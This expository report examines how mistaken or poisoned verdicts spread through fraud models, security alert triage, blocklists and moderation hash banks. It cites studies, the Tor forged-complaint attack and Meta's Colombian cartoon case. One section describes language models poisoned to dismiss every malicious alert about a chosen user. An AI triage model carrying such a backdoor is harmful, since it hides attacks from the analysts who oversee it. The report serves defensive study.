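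Then a corrupted feature raises the false-positive rate to 1.5%. The model still detects 40 frauds, but there are now about 1,540 alerts. If the analysts pick 600 at random, they will see about 16 of the 40 frauds. The other 24 are among roughly 940 alerts that nobody opens. An attacker could therefore hide a detected fraud, without changing its score, by making other people's payments look suspicious.

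If Pellow releases the payments in the unopened alerts, 24 frauds go through, and any that nobody disputes are labelled legitimate in the training data. If it refuses them, it turns away about 915 honest customers, whose outcomes will be missing. It could also raise the alert threshold until analysts can review the whole queue again. That would let through some frauds the model used to flag, and somebody would have to remember to lower the threshold after the feature was repaired.

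Most teams would review the highest-scoring alerts first instead of choosing at random. This helps if frauds score higher than false alarms. But a corrupted feature that creates false alarms can also give them high scores, and then the team reviews those false alarms first.

### Exclusions that outlive their cause

Analysts can also shorten a queue with an exclusion, or suppression rule, which stops the system from raising alerts in particular circumstances. Suppose Pellow's supplier has again added hotel networks to its list of anonymising services by mistake. The analysts notice that nearly all the alerts about such services concern hotel guests, so they exclude payments made through anything on the list. A month later the supplier corrects the list, but Pellow's exclusion stays in place, so thieves' payments through real anonymising services no longer trigger alerts.

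Most research on exclusions and alert review comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for intruders. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules for such teams. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

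One of the rules raises an alert when a program reads the memory of the Windows process that holds login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added an ordinary Windows program to the rule's list of exceptions, a reasonable one-line response to false alarms. Removing such a line is harder because somebody has to find out why it is there, whether the reason still applies and whether anything now depends on it, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that nobody is responsible for doing this.

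They also found that exclusions lasted just as long when a rule was the collection's only protection against a particular technique. Of the exclusions that named a file path, a program without special privileges could meet 64.1% by choosing the right file name. These figures describe a shared rulebook, and a company may prune its own copy more carefully. In a sample checked by hand, about one in six of the changes that the test had identified as exclusions was something else.

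### From verdicts to labels

Exclusions change rules directly, and analysts' verdicts can also change a model when they are used as training labels. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of research since 2015, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe training on analysts' past decisions as a common way to build alert filters. Content moderators' decisions can also become training labels.

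A single analyst verdict may determine the labels of many alerts. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022) describes a project that took its labels from comments analysts left on filter rules. If a comment said that a rule filtered out benign activity, every alert the rule had caught could count as a false positive, including alerts that nobody had opened. An attacker whose activity matched such a rule would have that activity labeled benign without having to deceive anyone. The DeepCASE system groups similar sequences of events and asks analysts to label each group. In its evaluation, this cut analysts' workload by about 90%, but a wrong verdict would apply to the whole group.

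An analyst's verdict can also be worded in a way that hides what the analyst meant. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven operations centres. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant had happened, from benign triggers, in which a rule correctly detected activity that the organisation had a legitimate reason for. One company, for instance, knowingly ran vulnerable old versions of Java, and its rules kept correctly reporting them. Another sold a product called a "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm because the name resembles a database command that attackers use.

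If analysts record both mistaken alarms and correct alarms about accepted vulnerabilities as "false positive", a model trained on their verdicts may learn to ignore vulnerable software in general, even though the analysts accepted it only on certain machines. Verdicts also reflect incentives. Some interviewees said that analysts at outside contractors reported too many alarms to their customers, partly because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines.

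### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention or trust that may follow from too many unhelpful alerts. Analysts get a lot of them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from one operations centre over four years. Ndichu and colleagues put the share linked to true attacks at about 0.01%. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran report that the same centre got between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and that 49% of alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation.

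It is less clear that the volume of alarms makes analysts miss attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the retailer Target, whose new security software detected the malware behind a huge theft of card data in 2013. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism about alarms may have been to blame, but one incident can't establish this.

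*Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, an interview study by Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a major problem. The disagreement with Alahmadi and colleagues may be partly about definitions. The analyst who gave them the 99% figure in their title was mostly counting benign triggers, which other analysts wouldn't call false positives.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect directly. They recruited 52 people, mainly through university mailing lists and computer security courses, and kept the results of 51. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about users who appeared to log in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alarms were false for one group, compared with 86% for the other.

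| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, but it didn't miss significantly more true alarms, and its overall accuracy was almost identical to the other group's. A much smaller share of the alarms it escalated were true, mostly because more of the alarms it saw were false. Someone who escalates 83% of true alarms and 20% of false ones will be right in about 80% of escalations if the two kinds are equally common, but in only about 40% if there are seven true alarms and 43 false ones.

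A flood of false alerts can therefore spoil the "fraud" labels in a system that learns from verdicts, even if the analysts work as carefully as before. The experiment can't rule out fatigue in real jobs, because each session lasted only about an hour. Layman and Roden also note that an earlier study found people worse at spotting malicious emails when only about one in 100 emails was malicious.

### Agreeing with the machine

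Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. The most direct test with security staff is a randomised trial by Bono (2025), reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, whose product he was testing. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

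Fifty-six analysts saw an AI assistant's verdicts and explanations. A control group of 52 worked without the assistant, and another 59 received the emails in the assistant's order without knowing the reason for it. The assistant had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by attaching false verdicts with plausible explanations. The table shows the share of emails that analysts misjudged.

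| Email | Assistant's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

Correct advice from the assistant prevented many false positives, but a wrong "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. The differences were not statistically significant when the assistant's verdict was "malicious".

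Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the assistant's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, compared with 80% of its "malicious" ones, so they had good reason to check the "not malicious" verdicts less. Each analyst also saw only one planted error of each kind. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that review will expose a poisoned model. Of 100 malicious emails that such a model wrongly cleared, analysts working alone would catch about 83. Analysts who saw the model's verdicts would catch about 54 and give the other 46 an expert's "not malicious" label.

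Microsoft's product normally closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this design, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and could better spend their time on other work. The argument is reasonable as long as the assistant is accurate. But if somebody has corrupted it to clear particular emails, automatic closing keeps those emails from analysts, who would have caught about half of them. It also removes the human verdicts that might have corrected the next model. A company could send analysts a small random sample of the closed emails, with the verdicts hidden, and still save most of the time.

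Evidence from other fields is mixed on how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An analyst with 600 alerts to clear might also leave mistakes uncorrected for this reason.

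### One operations centre's AI assistant

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, observed how analysts at a large university used an AI assistant on real alerts. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report, and the analyst decided how to close the case. Six analysts used it on 108 cases over about three months. They reused some or all of its text in 91% of their closing reports, but kept its verdict in 67%.

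Local knowledge explains many of the differences. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such connections for their own projects, but the assistant had no tool that could provide this information.

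The assistant and the analyst disagreed outright in seven cases, and each time the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst chose "benign". Banstola and colleagues think only one was a clear mistake by the assistant. Five of the others were disagreements about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation. If an attacker had corrupted that reputation data, the analysts who relied on it would have been wrong to overrule the assistant.

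No analyst changed a "benign" draft to "malicious". The drafts may have been right, or the analysts may have shown automation bias. The study had no independent check of accuracy, so it can't distinguish between the two. In 26 cases, analysts deleted the assistant's expressions of uncertainty. A model trained on the closing reports would therefore learn from verdicts that looked more certain than the evidence justified.

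### How review catches an error or confirms it

An analyst can catch an injected error if she has evidence that the error hasn't affected. Suppose she opens an alert about a hotel guest whose payment is marked as coming through an anonymising service. If she looks up the owner of the internet address, she will find a hotel chain. She can then clear the guest and report the error in the list of anonymising services, which helps every other guest too. Calling the cardholder would also settle the case, but it wouldn't reveal the error in the list.

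If she relies on the screen, she sees the same corrupted feature the model used and will probably reach the same conclusion. Her agreement adds no new evidence, but Pellow records it as a human verdict, so the model and the analyst appear to have confirmed each other. Some systems give such verdicts extra influence. The design by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, for example, trains a separate model on recent ones. Whether the mistake spreads further depends on how many new errors the retrained model makes.

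Missing evidence can also mislead a reviewer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares language-model systems that investigate alerts by searching an organisation's records. The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were attacks. With the five existing approaches, between 97 and 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that found nothing, compared with ten for the paper's own system, AIDA.

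AIDA wrongly dismissed four of those ten attacks, but only three of the other 215. The empty searches didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, because some attacks may leave fewer traces and be harder to recognise. Still, an attacker who can delete or delay records might get an alert dismissed without planting any false information.

Analysts also make mistakes when they review alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated analysts who were assumed to recognise 90% of real attacks, and varied how many alerts they could check. Compared with minimal review, checking every alert cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%. At Pellow, analysts who recognised fraud at the same rate would clear about four of the 40 frauds in a fully reviewed queue. Those four would enter the training data as legitimate payments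 that a person had checked.

### How reliable the verdicts are

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own operations centre. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and to explain why. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but only 22 of the 72 (31%) were both right and correctly explained.

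In one case, a developer's software caused a false alarm. Eleven of the 12 analysts called it false, but only one correctly explained why. In another, a computer had tried to contact a server that controls malware, and three analysts wrongly called the alarm false. Some of those who got it right explained their answer only by repeating the alarm's name or copying the monitoring system's output. Experience and confidence didn't predict good explanations. The best analysts compared several log entries and checked them against the centre's list of equipment.

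The study covers one centre and a short exercise, so 83% isn't a general measure of label quality. The weak explanations matter most after an attack. If Pellow discovers that a feature was corrupted for a month, it needs to know which verdicts relied on that feature. Pellow could keep a label with the note "foreign address, anonymising service, but cardholder confirmed by phone", but if the note were only "looks suspicious", it would have to review the case again or discard the label.

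People may also disagree about what deserves an alert. In *Moving Metric Detection and Alerting System at eBay* (2020), reviewers given the same written definition of an alert did not agree on more than half of the labels. They were judging unusual movements in business statistics, which may be more ambiguous than a disputed payment. Pellow could easily measure disagreement among its own analysts by giving the same alerts to two of them, but two analysts who read the same corrupted feature may agree and both be wrong.

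### Few tests in real use, and fewer against attackers

In a survey, Ndichu and colleagues identified 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts. Only nine had evidence from real operations, and members of the survey team had co-written four of those. Six of the nine were peer-reviewed tests of a system, two were company or preprint studies, and one measured real alerts without testing a system. The other 78 relied on public test data, simulations or more limited evidence.

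Only seven of the 87 studies involved what the survey calls collaboration, in which the system and the analyst adapt to each other. Another 25 described systems that helped analysts decide, and 55 described systems that screened alerts without human feedback during operation. Research has therefore paid little attention to how an analyst's mistake could change the system, which could then influence the analyst.

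Tests against adversaries were also rare, especially for systems that rank alerts or use language models. Ndichu and colleagues warn that feeding analysts' decisions back into detection rules could cause "suppression drift" or blind spots that an attacker controls. For example, the fraud ring that sent harmless purchases through anonymising services to weaken a feature might also lead Pellow's analysts to exclude such payments from alerts. Ndichu and colleagues recommend keeping an auditable record of changes based on analysts' feedback. They don't report anyone carrying out such an attack.

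### Poisoned language models

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested what could happen if a security team used a poisoned language model to sort its alerts. The poisoning was meant to make the model dismiss alerts about one user. They compared poisoned versions of two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, with versions trained on clean data.

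| Model | Training | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Target user's malicious alerts wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned Qwen3 and Llama models both dismissed every malicious alert about the target user. But the clean Qwen3 model dismissed 71% of them, so poisoning raised its dismissal rate by only 29 percentage points, compared with 80 for Llama. A team that tested only the poisoned Qwen3 model might have blamed the attack for mistakes that the clean version also made.

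Karlsen and Eilertsen stress that the poisoned models might look like an improvement, because they still did far better on ordinary alerts than the untrained versions, which scored about 18%. But 85% of the ordinary alerts in the study's data were harmless, so if the test set had the same mix, a model that dismissed every alert would have scored about 85%, slightly more than the poisoned models. The published figures don't show how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught. The models may have become poor at recognising malicious alerts in general, which a team would notice more easily than a failure confined to one user.

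The alerts were also artificial, short and identical in structure, and Karlsen and Eilertsen didn't test the models in a working operations centre. A real investigation would include more evidence, which might make the poisoning less effective or harder to detect.

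## Automated blocklists and how wrong entries persist

When an analyst wrongly confirms an alert, the mistake affects one case. If Pellow then adds the customer's card or internet address to its blocklist, every later payment that matches the entry is also blocked, and no analyst sees those payments. Many companies also enforce lists from outside organisations, so they may turn customers away because of someone else's mistake.

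### The life of an entry

The oldest shared blocklists helped email providers reject spam. A mail server looks up the sender's address through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, and can refuse the message if it finds an entry. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports more than 700 public lists of this kind and describes how operators should run them. Other services use the same technique to check web visitors and transactions.

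A blocklist entry starts with evidence, such as a message to a spam trap (an email address that no real person uses), a user's complaint or a connection to a honeypot (a decoy computer). Software can also collect suspicious addresses from written reports about attacks, but these reports mention harmless sites too. *TagZilla* (2026) describes a tool whose first filter recognises popular domains as harmless. A language model then has to judge the less popular ones from the wording of the report.

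The list's operator decides how much evidence justifies an entry. Some operators list a whole range of addresses after abuse from a few of them. Lewis and Sergeant don't object to this as long as the operator discloses it, since some mail administrators want an aggressive list. They also mention "spite listings" of people who had insulted the operator.

An entry can be accurate and still block many innocent people, because hundreds or thousands of users may share one address. If one customer of a mobile network sends spam, listing the network's shared address will affect every other customer who uses it. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that under 2% of active addresses carried over 40% of traffic in IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address.

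A blocklist entry takes effect only when other organisations enforce it, and tens of thousands of sites may use a popular list. Lewis and Sergeant hold those sites responsible for what they refuse, but say that they do a poor job of monitoring the lists they use. When closing a list, some operators have made it report every internet address as listed, to force users to stop consulting it. A site that hadn't noticed the closure could then reject all its mail.

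Lewis and Sergeant recommend that entries expire unless the reason for them still exists. Operators should answer removal requests within two days, and within seven at most. If a detection method misfires, they should delete everything it produced, including entries that are only slightly doubtful. Many automated lists can remove an address on request with no questions asked, because they will soon list it again if the abuse continues. Lewis and Sergeant report from experience, without figures, that some automated lists make more errors as time passes since the last detection.

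Fast removal also unblocks some addresses that later resume abuse. *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019) found that the most persistent address reappeared in abuse reports every 5.5 weeks on average, and suggested that lists could wait longer before removing entries. But only a few addresses kept coming back. For most, the average gap between periods of reported abuse was more than 100 weeks, so a longer wait would catch a small number of repeat offenders and keep many other addresses on the list for no benefit.

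### Why wrong entries last

Suppose a guest's infected laptop sends spam from Ines's hotel, and a list operator adds the hotel's IP address. The guest leaves the next day and the spam stops. Pellow uses the list, so it refuses payments from everyone else at the hotel. As with Ines's book order, it doesn't learn whether these payments were fraudulent. It also has no scores for them, because it checks the blocklist before scoring.

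Copying between blocklists prolongs wrong entries, as it did with antivirus verdicts. Suppose list A removes an entry seven days after the last sign of abuse. List B copies everything on A and keeps each entry for 30 days after it last appeared there, and list C does the same with B. A single false report on day 0 then keeps the address on A until day 7, on B until day 37 and on C until day 67. If A also counts an appearance on C as a sign of abuse, A will renew the entry indefinitely, even if nobody reports the address again.

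Pellow's model might also use the number of lists that name a buyer's address as a feature, which here would be three because of one false report. If Pellow refuses most payments from listed addresses and labels the refusals as fraud, nearly every payment from a listed address will appear as fraud in its training data. The next model may then give the lists even more weight, however inaccurate they are. This risk is inherent in such a design, but the example is not a documented incident.

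A blocklist entry can also stay in place after the address or domain name changes hands. *DarkDNS* (2024) examined newly registered domain names that soon disappeared. Blocklists flagged 37,188 of them, and 1,072 of these were already on a list before their registration date, perhaps because of what an earlier owner had done. These entries weren't necessarily wrong, since a domain that disappears quickly may well have had a second malicious owner, but an honest buyer would inherit the entry too.

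### Sixteen months of Italy's Piracy Shield

There are unusually detailed measurements of how long wrong entries last in Piracy Shield, an Italian anti-piracy system. Copyright holders use it to report illegal streams, at first mainly of football matches, and internet providers must block the reported address or domain name within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the providers check the report first. The system doesn't rely on a machine-learning model, but its entries go through the same stages as those on a spam list.

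The regulator doesn't publish the list. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from a leaked copy, which they checked against public lookup services. Of the 10,918 internet addresses on it, 98.6% were still blocked on 4 June 2025, up to 16 months after being added. Only about half of the addresses still responded when the researchers probed them.

Domain names were unblocked more often, with 56% of the 42,654 names no longer blocked. The platform could originally hold only 18,000 names, and the regulator seems to have removed old ones to make room, so the removals probably had little to do with correcting mistakes.

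The researchers also found 453 addresses whose owners had first leased them out after the block began. Of these, 451 were still blocked, so the new users may have been unable to reach Italian customers because of something a previous user did. There was no way to request removal until Italy introduced a procedure in October 2024, and people can't use it if they don't know about the entry.

One blocked address belonged to the hosting company Hetzner, which had rented it to a legitimate Portuguese provider. The block disrupted 325 domain names for 16 days in May 2024. The provider noticed that it had lost email contact with Italian customers and, without knowing why, asked Hetzner for another address. That solved the provider's problem, but nobody contested the blocklist entry, and the original address was still blocked a year later.

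Sommese and colleagues found that the blocks were still affecting 510 websites unrelated to streaming, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. 131 addresses accounted for 508 of these websites. Across all the domains that the researchers counted as collateral damage, the blocks lasted about 320 days on average. They consider their results a lower bound because they couldn't see every website on the blocked addresses, or any other services that depended on them.

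Wrong blocklist entries are corrected faster when they affect well-known services. On 19 October 2024, a copyright holder reported a domain that Google Drive and YouTube depended on, and both services became unavailable in Italy. The block ended within hours, but its effects lasted through the next day because DNS servers had cached the old response.

### How accurate other lists are

Nobody has a complete record of which addresses are harmful, so researchers often compare lists with one another. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three free lists of dangerous domain names and found only 665 names on all three. They then checked the lists against a week of traffic from a research and education network, in which users looked up 1.79 million different names. The lists contained 27, 236 and 2,907 of the names users looked up, and none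 appeared on all three.

A small overlap between lists doesn't show which one is wrong, since the curators meant different things by "threat". But curators sometimes contradicted each other, with one blocking a frequently used name that another made sure to keep available. Plonka and colleagues also found that users couldn't easily find out why a name was on a list. Without that information, a company that copies an entry can't tell whether the original reason still applies.

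*BotScan* (2026) identified 382 live machines that controlled networks of hijacked devices, then tested three services by looking up each machine's address.

| Service | Malicious | Benign | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 300 | 6 | 76 |
| URLhaus | 267 | – | 115 |
| IBM X-Force | 80 | 302 | – |

*BotScan* counted an IBM result as malicious only if it had a risk score above 1 and belonged to one of three categories. It counted everything else as benign, so some of the 302 "benign" results may be addresses about which IBM had little information. The test also measures only missed threats. To measure wrong entries, researchers have to establish that an address is harmless, which is why the Italian study's manual inspection of websites is useful.

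Other studies measure how late blocklists add domains. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how long other lists took to add phishing domains listed by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The median delay was about four days for OpenPhish and PhishTank, but 931 days for Phishunt.io. An entry that arrives so late may describe a site that no longer exists. *DarkDNS* examined domains that existed only briefly. Of the 2,123 that any blocklist flagged, 94% were added only after they had been deleted, when the entry could affect nobody except a future owner.

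Lists also change at very different speeds. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) reported that 3% of entries changed daily on one list and 36% on another. A company that downloads both weekly would have a reasonably current copy of the first but a badly outdated copy of the second.

*Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) shows how quickly a blocklist goes out of date without updates. Snowflake helps people get around censorship by routing their traffic through volunteers' computers, whose addresses change often. A list of all the addresses seen so far covered about 80% of the next day's volunteers but only about 65% after a week. A censor would have to keep adding addresses, and if it never removed any, its list would fill up with the addresses of people who no longer volunteer.

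### Making a defence block normal traffic

The idea of turning automatic blocking against the people it protects comes from research on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. People took too long to study each new worm and write a signature for it, so Autograph, a system Kim and Karp described in 2004, generated signatures automatically. Such systems collect suspicious traffic, for example from honeypots, and look for shared strings of bytes. A filter then blocks any traffic that contains those strings.

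Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could exploit this process by sending traffic that looks like a worm but contains strings from legitimate requests. The system makes a signature from those strings, and its filter starts to block legitimate users. The attacker can therefore cut users off without overloading the network.

A system can screen out some harmful signatures by testing each new one on a sample of normal traffic and rejecting any that match. In 2007 Chung and Mok argued that this isn't enough, because normal traffic commonly has characteristics that let other harmful signatures pass. For example, the sample contains only past traffic. If a news site puts the date in its web addresses, an attacker could trick the system into generating a signature that contains the next day's date. The signature would match nothing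 in the sample and then block that day's articles.

Signature generators often tolerate a small number of false matches, so an attacker could also induce many signatures that each block one rarely visited page and are acceptable on their own. In tests of two signature generators, Chung and Mok's new attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google. Chung and Mok measured the damage with a method based on PageRank, which rates a page by the links that lead to it, so blocking an important page counted for more.

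### Making signatures useless

Another attack from 2006 had the opposite aim. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed how a worm could stop a system called Polygraph from producing a signature that would catch it. The worm changes most of its bytes with every copy but must keep the few it needs to break into a computer, and Polygraph tries to find those few.

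Polygraph allows for some harmless traffic among its suspicious examples by sorting them into groups. Each example starts as its own group, and Polygraph repeatedly merges the two groups whose shared strings would match the least normal traffic. Two copies of the worm share only the bytes needed for the break-in, so Polygraph would normally put them together.

To prevent this, the worm sends each copy of itself with a decoy that lacks the essential bytes but shares long random strings with that copy. If each byte in a signature independently matches normal traffic with probability p, a signature of L bytes will wrongly match with probability p^L. With p = 0.1, six essential bytes would match one normal message in a million, while twelve random bytes would match one in a trillion. Polygraph therefore merges each copy with its decoy instead of with another copy. The resulting signature contains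 only random strings, which the next copy of the worm won't have.

If each copy of the worm is sent with one decoy, half the suspicious traffic is noise. The Polygraph paper reported that the system could cope with 80% noise, but assumed that the noise was accidental. The decoy attack causes false negatives, which are harder to notice than the false positives caused by Chung and Mok's attack.

Both attacks were laboratory demonstrations, but the first kind has also occurred in practice. In 2013, doctored files made Microsoft's antivirus software block a printer installer.

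Later research has also found ways to trigger false positives without changing the signatures. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, worked out which byte patterns commercial virus scanners search for. An attacker who knows such a pattern can insert it into a harmless file, and the victim's own scanner will then block the file. Kozák and Jureček attacked machine-learning detectors in a similar way, and made harmless programs look malicious as successfully as they made malware look harmless.

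### Forged evidence against Tor, autumn 2024

In October 2024, somebody used automated abuse reports against the anonymity network Tor. Tor passes its users' traffic through servers called relays. Volunteers run the relays, often on machines they rent from hosting companies. A few servers called directory authorities maintain the list of relays.

According to the Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* by gus (2024), directory authorities began to receive complaints on 20 October that they were scanning other computers for open ports, and relay operators received similar complaints. An attacker elsewhere was actually sending the connection requests, with Tor addresses forged as the return address. Internet providers are supposed to stop customers from forging addresses, but some don't, and the attacker needed only one such provider.

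The requests went to port 22, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Any replies went to the Tor relays, so the attacker couldn't have learned which ports were open. But each contacted network was left with a record of a connection attempt that seemed to come from a relay. Security services on some of those networks automatically sent complaints to the company hosting the apparent source, such as OVH or Hetzner.

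After receiving such a complaint, one operator spent an hour or two searching his server for malware and found nothing. He then noticed replies from computers that his server had never contacted. Two of his other relays, in different countries, were getting them too. The attack had mainly targeted relays that pass traffic only within Tor and so had no reason to contact outside computers.

Hosting companies had little incentive to investigate complaints carefully. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024), an account from relay operators, explains that machines with many failed login attempts quickly end up on blocklists, and that hosting companies usually shut down a server after a few complaints, mostly without an appeal. One complaint that Hetzner forwarded listed only nine connection attempts over two days as evidence.

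The security company GreyNoise and others traced the source of the forged packets, which was shut down on 7 November. The Tor Project said the attack had temporarily taken only a few relays offline and had not affected users. In replies to gus's *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), one operator questioned whether so few relays had gone offline, because most people who run relays weren't on the mailing list. Another had lost ten servers at once and had only two back, though she thought her hosting company might have had other reasons for closing them.

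After 7 November, some operators still had to get their accounts reinstated, and some hosting companies were still blocking the directory authorities' addresses. Complaints kept arriving, partly because companies were working through a backlog. One operator reported seeing forged packets until 9 November and receiving complaints dated as late as 12 November.

This is a well-documented real attack on the links between evidence and enforcement. One company recorded the forged requests, a second received the complaint, and a third party lost its server. But nobody is known to have retrained a model on the false records, so the attack doesn't show how far those records would have spread through a model. The damage was also limited, perhaps because the operators found each other quickly and could explain to hosting companies what had happened, which would have been harder for the owner of a single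 small server.

Judy (2024), in *abuse of abuse notices*, recalled describing the same method in August 2022, when attackers used Hetzner's automated complaints to get other people's addresses blocked. When Judy reported the problem, a senior engineer at Hetzner told him to stop the forgery on his own network, which wasn't the source. Judy's company now discards every abuse report from Hetzner, including any that might be true. In the same discussion, another operator said the company sending complaints about Tor had admitted knowing they were wrong but refused to change its policy. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reported that WatchDogCyberDefense, which had sent many of the complaints, had started work on a way to recognise forged addresses.

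## Content moderation: image banks, mass reports and appeals

Social platforms keep blocklists of images and videos as well as addresses. A matching bank stores fingerprints of banned images or videos. Once a moderator adds an image to the bank, software can remove every other copy, including those no moderator has seen. If the moderator was wrong, those removals will usually be wrong too.

### From one decision to every copy

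Moderators typically review a post after a user reports it or software flags it. If they decide it breaks the rules, the platform may add its image to a bank. Software converts the image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of other posts. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital-rights group, thought Meta probably used perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar hashes. A copy with a watermark can therefore still match, but text written across the image is likely to prevent a match.

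A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then turns the grid into a 64-digit code, with a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose a platform treats two pictures as the same if their codes differ in at most six places. Each banned picture then blocks about 83 million codes. That is a tiny share of the 18 billion billion possible codes, so unrelated pictures should rarely match by chance.

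Meta has separate banks for different rules. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, explains that a bank can delete matching posts, cover them with a warning or leave them alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search posts already on the platform. Banks can also give guidance to moderators reviewing a matching post. The Center for Democracy & Technology worried that moderators who know about a match may be more willing to remove the post, and so repeat any mistake the first moderator made.

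A hash contains no information about why somebody posted a picture. This matters little for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere in any context. But a photograph of people killed in an attack could be terrorist propaganda in one post and news reporting in another, and hash-matching software would treat both posts the same way.

Companies also share hashes, as antivirus companies share verdicts. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, runs a database with 2.3 million hashes of 320,000 images and videos, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. That is about seven hashes per item, so correcting a mistaken item would mean finding and deleting several entries.

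### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia commented on another user's post with a cartoon parodying the crest of the national police. It showed three officers with raised batons beating and kicking a person on the ground, above the words "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick".

Meta removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, because the cartoon in it matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. The comment had three views, and nobody had reported it. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason to incitement of violence. The company later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

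Meta also removed other people's posts of the same cartoon because it was in the bank. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). In each successful appeal, a reviewer found nothing wrong with the cartoon, but it stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta then restored the comment, about a month after removing it, and reversed all the remaining removals and the related penalties.

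Meta told the Board how many posts the bank had removed but didn't let it publish the number, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. If one user in 20 appealed, the bank removed about 4,300 posts, but the real share could be very different.

The cause was a mistaken decision, not an attack. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked whether the Colombian government played any part, but the Board's decision describes no government involvement, nor any model that learned from the cartoon. The case is good evidence that one wrong entry can spread through a blocklist, but it isn't evidence of data poisoning.

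### How the safeguards failed

Meta had safeguards against this kind of mistake. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered a bank of this type, and the Oversight Board didn't explain in its decision how the cartoon got into the bank. Meta also had an alarm for entries that led to many successful appeals. It alerted Meta's engineers around the time the user's comment disappeared, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image.

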